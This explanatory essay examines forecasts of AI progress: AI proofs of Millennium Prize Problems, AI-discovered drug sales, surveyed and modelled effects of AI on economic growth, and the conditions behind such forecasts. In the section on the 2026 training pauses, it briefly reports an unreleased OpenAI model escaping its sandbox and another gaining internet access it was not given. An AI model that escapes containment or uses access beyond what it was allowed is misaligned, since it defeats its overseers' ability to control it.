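Including "assist" should raise the forecast, because the result counts even if a mathematician does much of the work. On a stricter Metaculus (2024) question, forecasters predict when an AI system "operating independently" will settle one of the problems and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 their median was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. These forecasts are no later than LEAP's, perhaps because the Metaculus question can resolve without waiting for the institute and its forecasters could take account of several more months of progress. Only 17 people had answered, so the comparison is weak.

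The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) lowers the forecast by requiring publication in a suitable refereed outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If LEAP's "credible reports" must meet the same standard, a solution has to be published by the end of 2028 to count for 2030.

A forecaster can separate the mathematics from these conditions by multiplying three probabilities, each assuming the previous step has happened. The numbers below are invented.

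| | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a correct solution found with AI at least two years before the deadline | 35% | 80% |
| The institute reports by the deadline that it is a solution | 70% | 90% |
| The mathematicians agree that AI's part was essential | 85% | 85% |
| Probability of a yes | 21% | 61% |

This forecaster's final answers nearly match the LEAP experts' medians of 20.4% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, but the forecaster thinks AI is much more likely to do the mathematics in time than these figures suggest. LEAP's published medians don't show how much its members deducted for the institute's delay or disputes over credit, so 60% may be well below the chance they gave to the mathematical achievement itself.

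### How one superforecaster reached 80%

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and one of LEAP's researchers, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, starting with the question's wording. Five mathematicians would judge whether assistance was "substantial", which left some room for interpretation, but the two-year rule almost ruled out a yes by the first deadline. A solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025, and the Clay Mathematics Institute would have had to approve it as soon as the two years were over. He put the chance of a yes by 2027 at 2%.

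He then looked for a base rate, meaning how often such problems had been solved in the past. The interviewer suggested one every 25 years, since mathematicians had solved one problem since 2000. Mayland rejected this because the problems are roughly 100 years old on average, much older than the prize.

He didn't turn this into a probability, but a rough calculation shows how much the choice of base rate matters. Seven problems open for 100 years each, with one solved, give a rate of one solution in 700 problem-years. Six problems over the next 15 years make another 90 problem-years, so at that rate the chance of at least one solution is 1 − e^(−90/700), or about 12%. At one solution every 25 years, it is 1 − e^(−15/25), or about 45%. Both figures are for mathematicians working largely without AI.

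Mayland found the current evidence harder to weigh. He thought the hardest questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, were closer to the Millennium Prize Problems than olympiad questions are, but he didn't know how much he could infer from them about problems that need years of thought. He gave most weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Later press reports suggested it was the Navier–Stokes problem. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis's remark was hype. He also saw a good chance of extremely powerful AI by 2040.

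He adjusted his estimate by imagining that it had turned out wrong and asking why. He might have believed too much hype, or assumed that whatever is hard for people is also hard for machines. He thought the second mistake was more likely, since AI tools were already helping mathematicians and would not get worse. His final estimates were 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

Most of the gap between the base rate and Mayland's 80% therefore comes from his judgement of AI progress and of one executive's credibility. His 40% for 2030 also assumes that the institute would act much faster than it did over the Poincaré conjecture, when it took seven years after publication to announce that the solution had met the conditions. The median superforecaster gave only 20.5% for 2030. Mayland suggested that others might not have seen Hassabis's remark, or might have given more weight to the fine print.

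### Drugs and the approval delay

LEAP asked what percentage, in 2027, 2030 and 2040, of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. A drug counts as recently approved if the US regulator approved it in the year of the sales or the year before. The AI methods must have become available after 2022.

The background material put the average time from a drug's first clinical trial to its approval at 10.5 years. At that pace, a drug that entered trials in 2024 would reach the market around 2034, too late for the first two dates. Drugs approved in 2039 or 2040 would typically have entered trials around 2029, so the 2040 forecast depends largely on how companies look for drugs in the late 2020s. Even a major new discovery method in 2035 would hardly affect it unless AI also made trials much shorter.

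Better drug candidates would help, but most would still fail in clinical trials. The panel read that 80–90% of the AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 trials had succeeded, compared with 40–65% historically. Their phase 2 success rate was 40%, in line with the historical rate. If phase 3 had its usual 58% success rate, about 20% of AI-discovered drugs would pass all three phases, compared with 9–15% historically. The phase 1 result comes from only 24 molecules, and companies probably found most of them with older methods that the question excludes.

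Measuring sales rather than the number of drugs adds another source of chance. New drugs earn a mean of $600 million in their third year on the market but a median of only $260 million, so a few very successful drugs account for much of the total, and a single one could move the AI share by many percentage points.

AI can get credit more easily in the drug question than in the mathematics question. The Forecasting Research Institute will count a drug if the company's account of its discovery mentions at least one significant use of AI, and will ask outside experts only when it can't decide. It doesn't require evidence that chemists would have missed the drug without AI. If every laboratory uses AI by the 2030s, the share of drugs that count could approach 100% even if AI has made little difference to which drugs exist. This may be one reason the experts' forecasts for 2040 varied so widely,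 with the lowest quarter below 10% and the highest quarter above 50%.

### What a well-funded laboratory could do

The AI Impacts surveys ask about feasibility rather than prizes or approvals. A narrow task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year. The 2023 survey forecast a 50% chance that it would be feasible for AI to solve problems like the Millennium Prize Problems by 2050. For downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help, a much easier piece of machine-learning research, the date was 2028.

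LEAP's median expert gave an even higher chance, 60%, by 2040, although LEAP's question also includes the institute's delay. The two forecasts come from different people asked almost two years apart, and LEAP's question allows AI assistance, while the AI Impacts question requires the AI to do the task.

A feasibility question can be difficult to settle, although settling it doesn't require waiting for journal publication. If a laboratory's AI solves one of the problems, the task was evidently feasible. But if no AI has solved one, perhaps no laboratory has tried hard enough, and no official body exists to decide whether more effort would have succeeded.

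### The claims of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which contains a proof by an unreleased AI system. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI answered that it can, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents that worked on the proof. If the proof is correct, AI appears to have solved the problem rather than assisted mathematicians in solving it.

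OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every logical step. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement it contains, but people still have to check that the statement is the right one and that the code matches the written argument. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) identified an estimate in OpenAI's paper that is stronger than the one in the corresponding code, so the Lean check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

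This probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the code does reflect a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, journal referees would still have to decide which one to judge.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released manuscripts on the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about the speed of algorithms. Neither is a Millennium Prize Problem, so the manuscripts can't affect the LEAP question, however important they prove to be.

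The third result was a partial solution to the Yang–Mills problem, which requires a proof that certain equations of particle physics are mathematically sound and a proof that they predict no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. The institute's rules require a complete solution, so this result wouldn't count.

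The proof shows how hard it could be to apply the test of AI's contribution. It builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s. A mathematician who agrees might say that the result could have been produced without AI, while another might reply that ten such mathematicians did not exist.

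The strongest claim so far is of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November, having developed it with the company's model Claude. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain it was correct. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

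Alpöge says AI helped, so that condition is easy to meet. But the formal proof runs to about 17 million lines, and Maynard says nobody fully understands it yet. Five specialists may be sure the proof is correct and still struggle to say how original Claude's part was. International Business Times mentions a rival human proof announced the same day, which, if correct, would weaken the case that AI was necessary.

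Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a second Navier–Stokes proof on 20 November. It concerns a fluid with no external force acting on it, whereas OpenAI's solution includes one. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside the team had checked the second proof.

### What would settle the LEAP question

As of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted any of these solutions under its prize rules. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), it wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement of a verified Riemann proof historic, but says that mathematicians must still struggle to reach a rigorous human understanding.

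The Forecasting Research Institute might accept a statement like this as a "credible report", depending on how strictly it reads its criteria, which don't include winning the prize. The table is based on the assumption that the institute doesn't change its rules and that the mathematicians credit AI wherever the question requires their opinion.

| Deadline | If the solution must meet the prize rules | If a clear statement that a solution exists is enough |
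|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Almost certainly no | Yes, if the institute makes one by then |
| End of 2030 | Yes, if a solution is in a suitable outlet by the end of 2028 and the institute accepts it by the deadline | Yes, if the institute makes one by then |
| End of 2040 | Yes, if a solution is in a suitable outlet by the end of 2038 and the institute accepts it by the deadline | Yes, if the institute makes one by then |

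Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 depends on the strict reading of the question. Under the looser reading, a single sentence from the prize institute next year could change the answer from an almost certain no to a yes. The Forecasting Research Institute can't get that sentence by asking for it, because the prize rules forbid the prize institute to respond to requests to recognise a solution. But the Forecasting Research Institute could announce now which reading it will use.

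Under the strict reading, publication is the next step. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI has said it won't try to win the prize. That doesn't disqualify its proof, since the institute doesn't accept direct submissions, but the proof can't qualify if OpenAI never publishes it in a suitable outlet. The institute can relax its conditions for outlets if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. It can also change any of its rules. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that discussions about the prize were continuing.

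## How the effect of AI on economic growth is forecast

A growth forecast is easy to check because the US government regularly publishes gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. But the forecaster's assumptions about AI are harder to infer. Someone who expects 2.5% growth may doubt that AI will improve much, or may expect very capable AI that firms are slow to use.

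Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs about how fast AI will progress from beliefs about its economic effects in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They first asked forecasters how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by the end of 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. They then asked for forecasts of growth, productivity, employment and inequality, both in each scenario and overall.

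The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Only 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, although the pay was $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more likely to be European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers, which changed the growth forecasts only slightly.

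The table gives the average probability of each scenario and the median forecast of annual growth in real (inflation-adjusted) GDP. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Probability of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
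| Probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| **Growth, 2025–2029** | | | | |
| Overall | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) |
| If slow | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| If moderate | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| If rapid | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) |
| **Growth, 2045–2049** | | | | |
| Overall | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 2.5% (1.0–5.0) | 3.0% (1.0–5.0) |
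| If slow | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| If moderate | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| If rapid | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

The economists forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.5% a year in 2025–2029, close to the 2.4% a year of the five years before the survey. Their forecast is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Even with rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s is below the 1951–1973 average of 4.06%.

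### From three scenarios to one growth rate

By the law of total probability, a forecaster's overall expected growth is the average of their expected growth in each scenario, weighted by the scenario's probability:

E[g] = P(slow) · E[g | slow] + P(moderate) · E[g | moderate] + P(rapid) · E[g | rapid]

With the economists' figures for 2025–2029, this gives

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) = 2.47%

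which matches the 2.5% they forecast directly. The same calculation for the AI experts in 2045–2049 gives 3.7%, well above their direct forecast of 3.0%. The gap may come only from applying the formula to group medians. The researchers asked experts to review inconsistent answers, and they dropped any overall forecast that remained outside the range of that person's three scenario forecasts. But someone who gave 2%, 4% and 10% for the scenarios could pass that test with any overall figure from 2% to 10%.

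The formula also shows that a change in the growth expected under rapid progress can raise the forecast more than a change in the probability of rapid progress. An economist who accepts the growth figures above and becomes certain of rapid progress raises the 2025–2029 forecast only from 2.5% to 3.3%. The forecast rises to 6.2% if the economist instead keeps the 14% probability but expects 30% growth in the rapid scenario.

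### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about growth

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters differ mainly over how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they combined the slow and moderate scenarios and split the total variance of the growth forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | AI experts, 2045–2049 |
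|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

For the economists' first forecast, disagreement about how AI will affect growth is about 50 times as large as disagreement about how capable AI will be. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities, but nearly all of that share comes from individual economists' uncertainty rather than disagreement among them.

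Despite the 0.3% figure, economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect growth to be only about a percentage point higher if progress is rapid. The variance it produces rises with the square of that gap, so a ten-point gap would make it 100 times as large. In the paper's worked example, two imaginary forecasters expect 8% and 6% growth with rapid progress, and disagreement about the scenario's probability outweighs disagreement about growth. The result is therefore reliable for people who think capable AI will change growth modestly, but it can't settle a dispute with those who expect AI to transform the economy, because the sample contained few of them.

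Respondents may also disagree about growth partly because they imagined different AI systems. The "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent may have imagined systems that barely qualify and another far more powerful ones. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because most of the written explanations that departed from the scenario did so in the same way, with faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

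A comparison with LEAP supports their view. LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, but still forecast 2.5% growth for 2025–2029. Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's economists expected 3.0% growth in those years, while its computer scientists expected 5.0%.

### Jobs, wages and wealth

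The researchers asked about other outcomes in the same two steps. Total factor productivity is how much output the economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one.

| Median forecast for 2050 | Latest figure shown | Economists, overall | Economists, if rapid | AI experts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
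| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Share of output paid to workers | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80.1% |
| Median household income, in 2023 dollars | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Economists expect most people who lose work to AI to leave the labour force rather than look for new jobs, so they forecast little rise in unemployment. They expect participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, mostly because the population is ageing. In the rapid scenario, it falls by a further 4.2 points, or about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million jobs.

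The medians for the rapid-progress scenario cover two groups with quite different expectations. Sixteen of the 66 economists with usable growth forecasts expected at least 5% growth in that scenario by 2030. Their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% for the others. Someone who thinks AI can replace most workers tends to expect both faster growth and fewer jobs, so combining one group's growth forecast with the other's employment forecast would describe a future that few respondents expected.

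### How the questions shaped the answers

The dates in the first growth question limit the relevance of the rapid scenario. Respondents forecast average growth from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, but the AI systems in the scenario need to exist only by the end of 2030, so most of that growth would happen before the systems arrived. The forecast for 2045–2049 is a better guide to their effect, although a boom that began in 2032 and ended by 2044 would fall outside both periods. Slow progress up to 2030 doesn't rule out very capable AI by 2045, which may be why AI experts expect 2.6% growth in the later period even in the slow scenario.

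Averaging growth over five years hides sudden change. Four years of 2.5% growth followed by one year of 10% average about 4%. A forecast for the final year alone would show the acceleration, but a recession or recovery that year could distort it.

Respondents could enter extreme growth rates, although the researchers asked experts to double-check anything above 30%. In the analysis, Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% to keep a few outliers from dominating the variance, although a quarter of AI experts had given a median of 10% or more for the late 2040s with rapid progress. They also fitted a symmetrical bell curve to each person's growth forecasts, which can't represent a small chance of explosive growth. For example, someone who sees an 80% chance of 3% growth and a 20% chance of 30% has a median of 3% but an average of 8.4%, whereas the median and average of a symmetrical curve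 are equal.

The form was also awkward for forecasting catastrophe. Respondents had to enter −100% if economic activity ceased, but they gave only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so a 5% chance of extinction could leave all three unchanged. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, as expecting growth of about 5% a year until it does. Taken alone, that growth rate would suggest moderate optimism.

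The scenarios, like LEAP's, don't specify how widely AI is adopted, so respondents had to forecast adoption themselves. A separate question about how much of the economy would use such systems would show whether an economist who forecasts 3.5% growth expects slow adoption or small benefits.

Confusing a level with a growth rate can cause much larger errors. An economy that is 7% bigger after ten years because of AI has grown about 0.7 percentage points faster each year. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI could add $2.6–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, about 3.3% of output at the midpoint. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024) treats this as 3.3% of extra growth every year, or 33% in a decade. But a contribution of that size raises output by 3.3% once, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth if it builds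 up over ten years.

### Counting the tasks AI can do

Economists can also calculate growth from a model, and the result then depends on a few explicit assumptions. The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's from 2024. Karger and colleagues report that he expects AI to raise annual productivity growth by only about 0.07 percentage points in the near term.

He starts from the tasks that make up the economy. In its simplest form, the calculation is

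productivity gain ≈ (share of total costs in tasks that AI takes over) × (average cost saving on those tasks)

As an illustration, if AI takes over tasks that account for 5% of costs and makes them 14% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.7% over a decade, or about 0.07% a year. The result is small because Acemoglu thinks most tasks exposed to AI are of low value, can't yet be automated reliably, or both.

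Later estimates that count more tasks as ones AI can do are several times higher. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5–1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how many firms adopt AI and how many tasks it can do profitably. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD estimated 0.25–0.6 points, after allowing for sectors that make little use of AI and so limit the overall gain.

A more basic objection is that Acemoglu's method describes a fixed set of abilities, while AI is improving quickly. If AI took over tasks that make up 60% of costs and halved the cost of each, the same formula would give a 30% gain, or about 2.7% a year for ten years. The low estimate therefore applies to AI like that of 2024 and is of little use for forecasting growth in the rapid scenario. Even the higher figure leaves out new products and discoveries. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains to be temporary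 unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

### When machines replace workers and researchers

The models behind the highest forecasts start from the premise that AI can replace people in both production and research. A standard model of output is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital such as machines, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If α is 0.4, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 32%, because each machine has fewer people to run it. But if machines can do the workers' jobs as well, the formula becomes Y = A · K, and doubling the machines doubles output. With constant technology, the economy then grows at the rate

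g = s · A − δ

where s is the share of output invested and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If s is 20%, A is 0.4 and δ is 5%, growth is 3%. Doubling A raises it to 11%, and doubling it again raises it to 27%.

If AI also does the research that raises A, a larger economy can pay for more research, which makes the economy grow faster still. Philip Trammell, who also worked on the Chicago Fed study, and Anton Korinek reviewed such models in 2023. In some of them, the growth rate increases without limit. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports their view that there are no compelling theoretical reasons to dismiss such outcomes. This is a weaker claim than a forecast, because a consistent model can still rest on a false premise. Land, energy and materials would also eventually limit growth.

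*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites a suggestion by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that economic growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and were more cautious, giving explosive growth by 2100 about a 50% chance, assuming that someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

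### Whether bottlenecks would hold

Most economists in the Chicago Fed study expect something to slow AI's effect on growth, even if the technology advances rapidly. They most often mentioned the time firms need to adopt a technology and reorganise around it, and they compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and one wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first." Other obstacles they mentioned were an ageing population, trade wars and political unrest.

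The delay explains the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* gives an average of 25 years before earlier general-purpose technologies had profound effects on productivity. Twenty-five years after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 is 2047, the middle of the second forecast period. An economist who expects only 3.5% growth then, after rapid progress by 2030, needs a longer-lasting obstacle to explain that forecast.

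Work that AI can't do is one possible limit on growth. Suppose that everything the economy produces requires ten equally long steps, and AI does nine of them for free. The workers from those nine steps can move to the tenth, but output still can't rise more than tenfold. Spread over 25 years, a tenfold rise is 9.6% growth a year. If AI does only half of the steps, output can at most double, which is 2.8% a year over the same period.

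By the same arithmetic, growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply output about 700 times, so people could be essential for no more than about 0.14% of the work. The real limit is less strict, because customers can switch to goods that AI makes cheaply. Still, the calculation shows why forecasters who agree that AI will do "most" work can disagree widely about growth.

Proponents of very fast growth reply that earlier technologies hit bottlenecks because people had to operate them. Factories that adopted electric motors needed people to redesign them and train their staff. AI that matches people at every task could do that work itself, and a company could run as many copies of it as its computers allowed. Robots could build the power stations and chip factories that are in short supply. Countries would also have a growing incentive to remove the remaining obstacles, since a country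 that allowed automation would soon be far richer than one that banned it.

This reply is strong if AI and robots can do everything, but that premise is disputed. The rapid scenario falls slightly short of it, because people still set the overall direction and AI surpasses them at most tasks, not all. Even with full automation, clinical trials and planning disputes would still take time. On the other hand, Karger and colleagues concede that the prominent charts of past growth in their survey may have anchored respondents too closely to history.

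### Growth expectations in interest rates

Financial markets offer a forecast that nobody has to elicit. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. In a standard model,

r = ρ + γ · g

where r is the real interest rate (after inflation), g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, while expected growth of 10% implies 11%. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save, so fear of extinction should raise rates as well. If long-term real rates stay at a few per cent, the model implies that investors as a group expect neither outcome soon.

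Unlike survey respondents, investors have money at stake, but turning interest rates into a growth forecast requires strong assumptions. Nobody knows precisely how much expected growth raises interest rates (γ), and government borrowing and central banks also affect rates. A bond price reflects an average over all possible futures, so a modest rate is compatible with a small chance of explosive growth. Expecting growth normally leads people to save less, but workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more while they still earn wages. That would hold interest rates down even if they expected the economy as a whole to boom.

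## The premises that the forecasts share

Most forecasts of AI milestones depend on premises that may not hold. Organisers state some of these premises, and readers can adjust for them with simple arithmetic. Others go unstated, and because many forecasters share them, an error in one of them could affect surveys, panels and trend models together.

### Allowing for stated conditions

AI Impacts told its HLMI forecasters to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible. LEAP's AGI dates are based on the assumption that most of its panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

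If C is the condition, the probability that the milestone arrives by year t is

P(by t) = P(C) · P(by t | C) + P(not C) · P(by t | not C)

LEAP's forecast is the easiest to convert to unconditional probabilities. If most panellists don't agree before 2100, they can't have agreed by any earlier year, so that case adds nothing to the total. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% that most will agree before 2100, so each unconditional probability is a fifth lower than the conditional one.

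| Year | Chance by then, if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation puts the overall median in 2057 or 2058, more than seven years after the conditional headline date.

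This is only an approximation, because group medians don't multiply exactly. Take three invented experts:

| | Chance that a majority agrees before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it does | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Expert B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Expert C | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall forecasts is 30%. The two figures would match if the experts who were surest of eventual agreement also expected it soonest. Checking how close the approximation is requires LEAP's individual answers.

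The HLMI forecast is harder to convert, because machines could still reach HLMI after a disruption. Suppose a reader accepts the 50% chance by 2042 but sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would halve that figure. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25%, or 45%. The reader has to estimate both the probability of a disruption and its effect, because AI Impacts published neither. The simplest correction to the AI Futures Project's dates is a delay. If precautions and regulation add a year in total, mid-2028 becomes mid-2029.

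### The training pauses of 2026

AI researchers last answered the HLMI question in December 2024, before the events that have made its condition important. In August 2026, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down (EconoTimes, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, 2026). That month another OpenAI model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

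The latest delay was Anthropic's decision to put off pre-training its next model until at least January, which Lotz reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says no safety incident caused it. Smaller experiments are continuing, which will recover some of the lost time, but Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

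Six weeks is about a third of one doubling of METR's time horizon if the doubling time is four months, and about half if it is 89 days. A six-week delay therefore matters slightly for a forecast of mid-2028 and hardly at all for one of 2042. If only one company waits, a competitor may still reach the milestone on the original date.

Legislation could cause much longer delays. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a fuller Chinese version of the article, describes Amodei's proposal for a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Regulators could extend this period considerably. The rule would weaken the feedback that the AI Futures Project expects to speed up progress. In the earlier example, where a 12-hour time horizon first doubles in four months, a rule that cancelled a 10% acceleration per doubling would delay reaching a work-year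 horizon by eight months.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have instead proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become, and raising the limit as safety methods improve. A limit above human level might not delay HLMI, though it would affect forecasts of what happens afterwards.

None of this is law, and it may never be. UA.News reports that President Trump was sceptical in September about the calls for a slowdown, and that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagrees with them. Researchers are divided too. Playtech reports that almost 40% in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down.

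If such a law passed, people could argue over whether it was a "major negative disruption", since its supporters wouldn't call it negative. The 2042 forecast no longer applies if the law counts as a disruption; otherwise, respondents should already have allowed for it. AI Impacts could settle this by stating in the question whether deliberate slowdowns count.

The pauses also show that disruption depends partly on progress, since OpenAI stopped training because of what its models had done. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and governments have a 50% chance of halting research if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Someone who learns that no halt occurred should lower the probability of fast progress from 50% to 36%, but someone who imagines a world in which nobody can interfere should leave it at 50%. AI Impacts' respondents could have interpreted "assume" either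 way, and their answers don't show which interpretation they used.

### Money and computing power

The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. Forecasting models based on computing power depend on this growth continuing. The most influential, published by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computing as the human brain is thought to require. Its original median estimate was around 2050, and later updates moved it earlier, partly because computing power had grown faster than expected.

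The growth depends on investors, who are influenced by forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that invest the most are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so their spending isn't independent evidence that the predictions are right. Forecasts of early dates attract money, which can help them come true. Gordon Moore similarly called his law on the growth of computer chips "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because chip makers feared falling behind it. If a few disappointing models make investors doubt the dates, investment can fall and make those dates harder to meet.

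In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He thinks it could take longer, partly because he expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. The table shows how much such a shortage could matter if a milestone required 1,000 times the computing power of today's largest training run (an invented figure).

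| Growth in computing power | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|
| Fivefold every year | 4.3 |
| Fivefold for two years, then twofold | 7.3 |
| Fivefold for two years, then 1.5-fold | 11.1 |

More efficient algorithms would shorten all of these times by reducing the computing power required. But if researchers need large experiments to find such algorithms, a shortage of computing power would slow that work too.

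### Work as a list of tasks

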